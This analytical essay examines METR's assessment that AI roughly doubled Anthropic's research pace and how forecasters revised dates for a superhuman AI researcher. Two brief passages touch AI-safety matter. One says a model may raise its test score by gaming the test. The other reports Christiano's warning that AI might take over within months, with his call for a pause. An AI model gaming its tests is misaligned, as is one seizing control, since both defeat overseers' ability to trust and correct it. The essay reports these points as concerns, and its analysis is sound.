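METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR took seriously at first or what changed its mind.

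The finding is relevant to the dispute over scarce chips but doesn't settle it, because the dispute is about a fixed supply and Anthropic can expect more chips in the next year. A company might have no serious shortage while its compute is growing, but still slow down sharply if that growth stopped.

dprkay names two limits that could appear later. Reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. Spending on AI agents may also become too expensive. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of researchers used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, and the figure had doubled in about five weeks. If the real cost is a tenth of the public price, as dprkay assumes, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day, or $1.5 million per researcher in a working year. An AI company might well pay that for its best researchers, but hardly for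 all of them after several more doublings.

METR concluded from the lack of observed bottlenecks that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The warning is reasonable, but it is not a forecast that the acceleration will continue, because the assessment didn't measure whether each gain in capability produces a larger one.

### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

The second document METR published on November 5 reviewed the 186-page public risk report Anthropic had released in August, which covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models now scored near the top of the best available tests.

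METR accepted the low rating but said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Small differences in the estimated acceleration matter because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2x. An estimate of 1.9x is below the threshold, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If the upper half of METR's interval is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true trend is above 2x. A company that waits until it is sure it has passed the threshold will therefore probably act well after passing it.

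The threshold is also measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's 2x is relative to the average over 19 months. If Anthropic's models once improved by 18 points a year for a sustained period, the policy would require 36 points a year, and 29 would be only 1.6 times the old maximum. Anthropic would reach its threshold sooner if it chose a slower baseline.

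METR's 80 percent estimate is clearer evidence on the policy's other condition, that AI plausibly explains the change, because AI would have contributed substantially even if it caused only half of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Within a week, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its prospectus, but based it on the progress it expected.

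McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, he said Anthropic had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also said Anthropic would use its promised report to explain where it stood in relation to its policy and to describe new safety and security measures. The most useful additions for outsiders would be the dates of internal models and the growth of experiment compute, which they could use to test METR's estimate without Anthropic revealing a new training method.

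## November 2026: Forecasts after the assessment, and the case against them

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts one to three years earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arriving before 2029 at 50 percent, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Lifland and colleagues all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

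They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. They thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

### From 2x to "five months ahead"

METR put the overall acceleration at about 2x and AI's share of it at about 80 percent. The project used these figures to derive an acceleration due to AI of 1.7x. The result is nearly the same whether the share applies to the added speed, which gives 1.67x, or on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x.

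The project put this five months ahead of AI 2027. The size of the lead depends on how one converts between the two measures, because the scenario's multipliers cover only software. If software accounts for half of progress, an acceleration of 1.7x requires a software progress multiplier of 2.4x. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027, so if it grows exponentially at a steady rate, it passes 2.4x around October 2026, the month METR's estimate is for. By this conversion, Anthropic is level with the scenario.

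If software supplies only a third of progress, the multiplier has to be 3.1x. OpenBrain reaches that in late January 2027 in the scenario, which puts Anthropic about three months ahead. Allowing for the delay between a discovery and a finished model would increase the lead, because METR measured models and the scenario's multipliers describe research. Even being level with OpenBrain would be a large change, because in August the project had estimated AI progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

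### A result the model had nearly ruled out

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November. A result this unlikely could mean that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate was too high.

Suppose AI's true contribution is either 1.2x or 1.7x, and the model favors 1.2x by 24 to 1. If METR's result was five times as likely under 1.7x as under 1.2x, the probability of 1.7x is still only 17 percent after the report. If it was ten times as likely, the probability is 29 percent. Someone who fully trusted the model would therefore conclude that METR had probably overestimated AI's contribution.

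Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong. This conclusion is defensible, since they had always adjusted the model's output by hand and other evidence also influenced them. But it makes their new forecasts depend heavily on METR's judgment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that judgment.

### The methods and their dates

The project used five simple methods and its main model:

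| Method | Main input | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress | AI's gains in taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Employees' own estimates | Uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks | The share of tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | AI's current effect on software research | The growth of that effect per point | July or December 2027 |
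| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumed software-driven explosion | The feedback from better AI to faster research | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimates | Only the simulations that match them | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method measures taste in standard deviations (SD) among human researchers, about two thirds of whom are within one SD of the average. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI's taste in the project's model rises by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At twice that pace, it rises by 6 SD a year.

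In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best would typically be about 3.2 SD above average. Starting in mid-September 2026, AI would reach that level on these dates:

| AI's taste in September 2026 | Gain per calendar year | Matches the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 6 SD | March 2027 |
| 2 SD below average | 6 SD | July 2027 |
| 2 SD below average | 4.6 SD | November 2027 |
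| 2 SD below average | 3 SD | June 2028 |

The third row uses Lifland's August input of 2.3 SD instead of 3. The last row uses the 2025 pace. Comparing it with the second row shows why the project considered METR's result so important. Doubling the pace brings the date forward by more than ten months, even if AI never speeds up research any further.

The weakness is that nobody has measured how good AI's research taste is. If it starts 2 SD lower, the result comes four months later. The straight line also may not continue up to the level of the best researchers, because they provide few examples to learn from.

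### Employees' estimates and automation levels

The labor uplift method gives the latest date. We can approximate its calculation with figures from earlier sections, though the project may have used others. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4x in April and 12x in October, which means it doubled every 3.8 months. In AI 2027, a SAR makes software progress 25 times as fast, which requires a labor uplift of 625x by the square-root rule. At that rate of doubling, uplift would grow from 12x to 625x in 5.7 doublings, reaching it in August 2028.

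The forecast is more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to exaggeration. If the true uplift in October was 5x and employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the forecast date moves only to the end of 2028. The growth rate could be wrong because the October poll covered only people who used the best internal model. If the figure for all staff was 8x, uplift doubled every six months and would reach 625x in December 2029.

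According to the project, exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, partly because it ignores the extra speed from automating more of the research. Employees' reports, in its view, may also be too optimistic.

The automation-levels method extrapolates from Anthropic's chart of the share of its research that Claude leads, which corresponds to Level 4. If that share follows an S-shaped curve from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August, it reaches 90 percent in February 2027 and 99 percent around June. But people still supervise work at Level 4. The share of tasks at Level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was zero, so a forecast of when AI will replace the researchers has no growth in that share to extrapolate from.

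Narayanan criticized such extrapolations before METR published its assessment. He expects Level 4 to approach 100 percent without any sudden change, because something similar has already happened in programming. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, though it's unclear how much users have gained.

He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will have similar ideas. He argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, so a company could automate more tasks without discovering more.

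This is a good objection to deriving a date from the share of automated tasks. It has less force against METR's estimate, which is based on how fast the finished models improved. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, whatever is causing the speedup is producing more than busywork.

### Uplift per ECI point

The fourth method estimates how much more AI speeds up software research for each one-point rise in its ECI score. The project reasons that this effect must have grown recently, and extends the growth in a straight line.

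In a simplified version, AI gave no help in October 2025, made software progress 2.4 times as fast a year later, and gains points at a steady rate. If each point had the same proportional effect, the multiplier would grow 2.4-fold every year and reach a SAR's 25x in June 2029. But if the effect per point started at zero and keeps growing in a straight line, then

software progress multiplier = 2.4^(*t*²),

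where *t* is the number of years since October 2025. After two years the multiplier is 2.4 to the fourth power, or 33x, and it passes 25x in September 2027. The project's own calculation gives July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. If employees' reports are accurate, AI was already helping then, so its help has grown less steeply, and the date moves to December 2027.

The choice between the two curves moves the simplified date by 21 months. A starting assumption and one recent estimate are not enough to determine which curve is right.

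### Davidson's toy model and the filtered simulations

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps speeding up progress without more chips. A SAR would have to come first, so the project dates it to 2027. But Forethought estimated a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at all after full automation, and the model does not cover the other 40 percent.

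The last method leaves the AI Futures Model unchanged but discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimates. When the project required simulations to show a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Unlike the simple extrapolations, this method includes the effect of further automation, so it can also forecast what happens after a SAR.

February is the least believable of these dates. Simulations that reach 1.7x so early usually do so because AI already has excellent taste, and in the median case its taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026. But people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently still supplying most of the key ideas that autumn. The filter also selects the extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test.

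The project then required simulations to also match an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, and the dates moved later. Most simulations that matched only the November figure had been rising too fast to match the May figure. With 1.2x in May, AI's added speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If the May figure had been 1.1x, the doubling time would have been 2.1 months.

### How much the methods confirm one another

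Most of the methods give a date in 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The taste method takes its pace from METR's estimate, the filtered model uses that estimate to select simulations, and the July version of the ECI method uses it for the recent speedup. The taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two also share assumptions about how taste improves.

The labor uplift method and the December version of the ECI method both use employees' estimates. METR also considered staff surveys when it judged how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The automation levels are a more independent source, but Anthropic had its own models assign the ratings. All the methods except Davidson's theoretical model therefore depend on recent evidence from one company.

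A single error could move several dates together. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. If AI accounts for 80 percent in each case, the simplified ECI calculation gives:

| Overall acceleration | Attributable to AI | Software progress multiplier | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.46x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.4x | September 2027 |
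| 3x | 2.1x | 3.2x | June 2027 |

An estimate at the low end delays the SAR by a year, while one at the high end brings it forward by only three months. A forecaster who allows for METR's uncertainty should therefore put the average date later than the central estimate suggests.

### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The first of their leading explanations concerns coding when AI is close to the automated-coder level.

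This is worth checking because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of such early speedups in its December 2025 revision. Coding agents then improved a great deal in 2026, and a model that assigns little speedup to nearly complete automation would underestimate their effect.

The date depends on which explanation is right. If AI's taste is better than the project thought, a SAR may be only months away. If nearly automated coding speeds up research more than the project thought, Anthropic could have reached 1.7x with AI whose taste is still poor. The filtered simulations would then start from too high a level, and the SAR would come later than February.

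Both could be partly true. Redwood Research's post on long software engineering (SWE) tasks, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, concluded that AI was further along than expected and also more useful at a lower level of capability. It therefore predicted faster progress in 2026.

### Research judgments that are hard to check

ronbodkin accepts much of the project's model but divides research taste into two skills. A researcher first tries ideas in small experiments and then runs the best one at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale. "Validity" is how well the measured gain corresponds to what the researchers really want, such as a more useful or more original model.

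AI can practice transfer, because the large run shows whether the small run's results carry over. ronbodkin credits this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Validity is harder to train, because a model may raise its test score by gaming the test, and people may find out only when they use it for real work.

In the new model, therefore, AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but its taste for validity improves by only 0.5 SD. The model also divides human researchers' time among writing code, judging experiments and overseeing agents. As in the project's model, compute grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress. Without any deliberate slowdown, the model forecasts that TED-AI will arrive in February 2029. If taste for validity also improves by 3 SD, the forecast moves to June 2027, close to the July 2027 median that ronbodkin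 gives for the AI Futures Project.

Making one skill improve six times more slowly thus delays TED-AI by only 20 months, because other parts of research keep speeding up. If AI needs another 3 SD of validity, that would take six years at the 2025 pace. At an average of 2.7 times that pace, it would take the 27 months from November 2026 to February 2029.

Both the 0.5 SD figure and the project's 3 SD are assumptions, but Redwood Research's post supports the distinction between the two skills. According to the post, AI's time horizon at 50 percent reliability is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's usual tasks. Its writer had expected a factor of four. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 is a lead of about 17 months.

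Validity could also improve more slowly than in ronbodkin's model. The essayist Tom Reed argues that outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Faster research inside a company would do little to speed up the collection of that data. If validity improved by 0.5 SD per calendar year, the same 3 SD gain would take until late 2032. The forecast therefore depends greatly on whether AI can learn this kind of judgment from more research or has to wait for feedback from the real world.

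### Christiano, Cotra and Mowshowitz

Some of the strongest warnings came from people who had once argued that change would be gradual. According to Mother Jones, Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

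A takeover in 2027 would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that he had once expected to come first. His new warning is about a fast takeoff, which he had thought possible but less likely, so it doesn't contradict his old forecast.

Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", meaning that this would follow if recent trends simply continued. She also expected AI that emerged from such a feedback loop to develop new weapons very quickly.

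That second claim depends on more than AI research. In February, before the assessment, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggested measuring takeoff by physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. She suspected that many people who worry little about AI expect general AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. A SAR in 2027 would not show that they are wrong.

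The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50 percent. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot, so he thought plans should also work if superintelligence takes longer.

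He also found the sudden revisions odd, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months. thezvi made only minor changes after METR's report. His criticism is fair to forecasters who had ignored the companies' statements. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so an outside assessment can justify a larger revision than the companies' own claims.

These warnings come from a small group. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and Cotra are married, and that even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Cotra herself called for far more and better evidence.

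### The case for slower progress

OpenAI's November figures give the most direct reason for doubt. The company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, even though some employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

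The disagreement matters because acceleration from spending lasts only while spending keeps growing faster than before. If AI caused half of a 2x acceleration, its contribution is 1.33x and the software progress multiplier is 1.67x. The simplified ECI calculation then puts a SAR in April 2028 instead of September 2027.

Naam's own argument starts from the much shorter tasks that AI completes reliably in real research. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated their length by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that even a hundredfold error is only about seven doublings. AI would make up the difference in a little over two years if the length doubles every four months, or in almost seven years if it doubles once a year.

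His case against a SAR in 2027 therefore rests mainly on his finding that the real-world length grows slowly, and that finding depends on how many of the tasks no AI could have completed. Redwood Research's post also reported shorter horizons on randomly selected internal tasks than on METR's, but only by a factor of two or three, and it reported no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Part of the difference is probably because the post used a 50 percent success rate and Naam used 80 percent. Company data are still a better source than one researcher's impression, and they count most against an early SAR, which would have to do long research tasks without human help.

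### Expert panels and Metaculus

Most of the later dates from expert panels and forecasting sites predate the assessment. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

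An 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that probability falling before 2050, implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The definition is demanding because AGI must be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a SAR could come years earlier. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

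In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. They could not have known METR's result in July, so their estimates are not evidence that they found it unconvincing.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had also given a much wider range before the assessment. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He thought nobody knew what would happen to progress once AI labor became abundant while compute stayed scarce. METR's result bears on that question only for a company whose chip supply is still growing.

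He also distinguished when AI could do the jobs from when it would actually do them. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90 percent of them, and a 50 percent chance that it would within ten years.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

These forecasts also differ in how they treat a pause:

| Forecast | Milestone | Forecast date | Made after METR's assessment? | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
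|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| ronbodkin | TED-AI | February 2029 | Yes | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a SAR | Probably by the end of 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | No | Not stated |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | No | Not stated |
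| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | No | Not stated |

The first four are about what could happen if companies and governments let development continue, while the last three are about what will happen, so a forecaster who expects a pause should give a later date for those. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 with no slowdown, and sees a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that year, the overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is 45 percent.

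OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice in 2026, and Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If such a pause happens and 2027 ends without a SAR, that alone won't show that their forecast was wrong.
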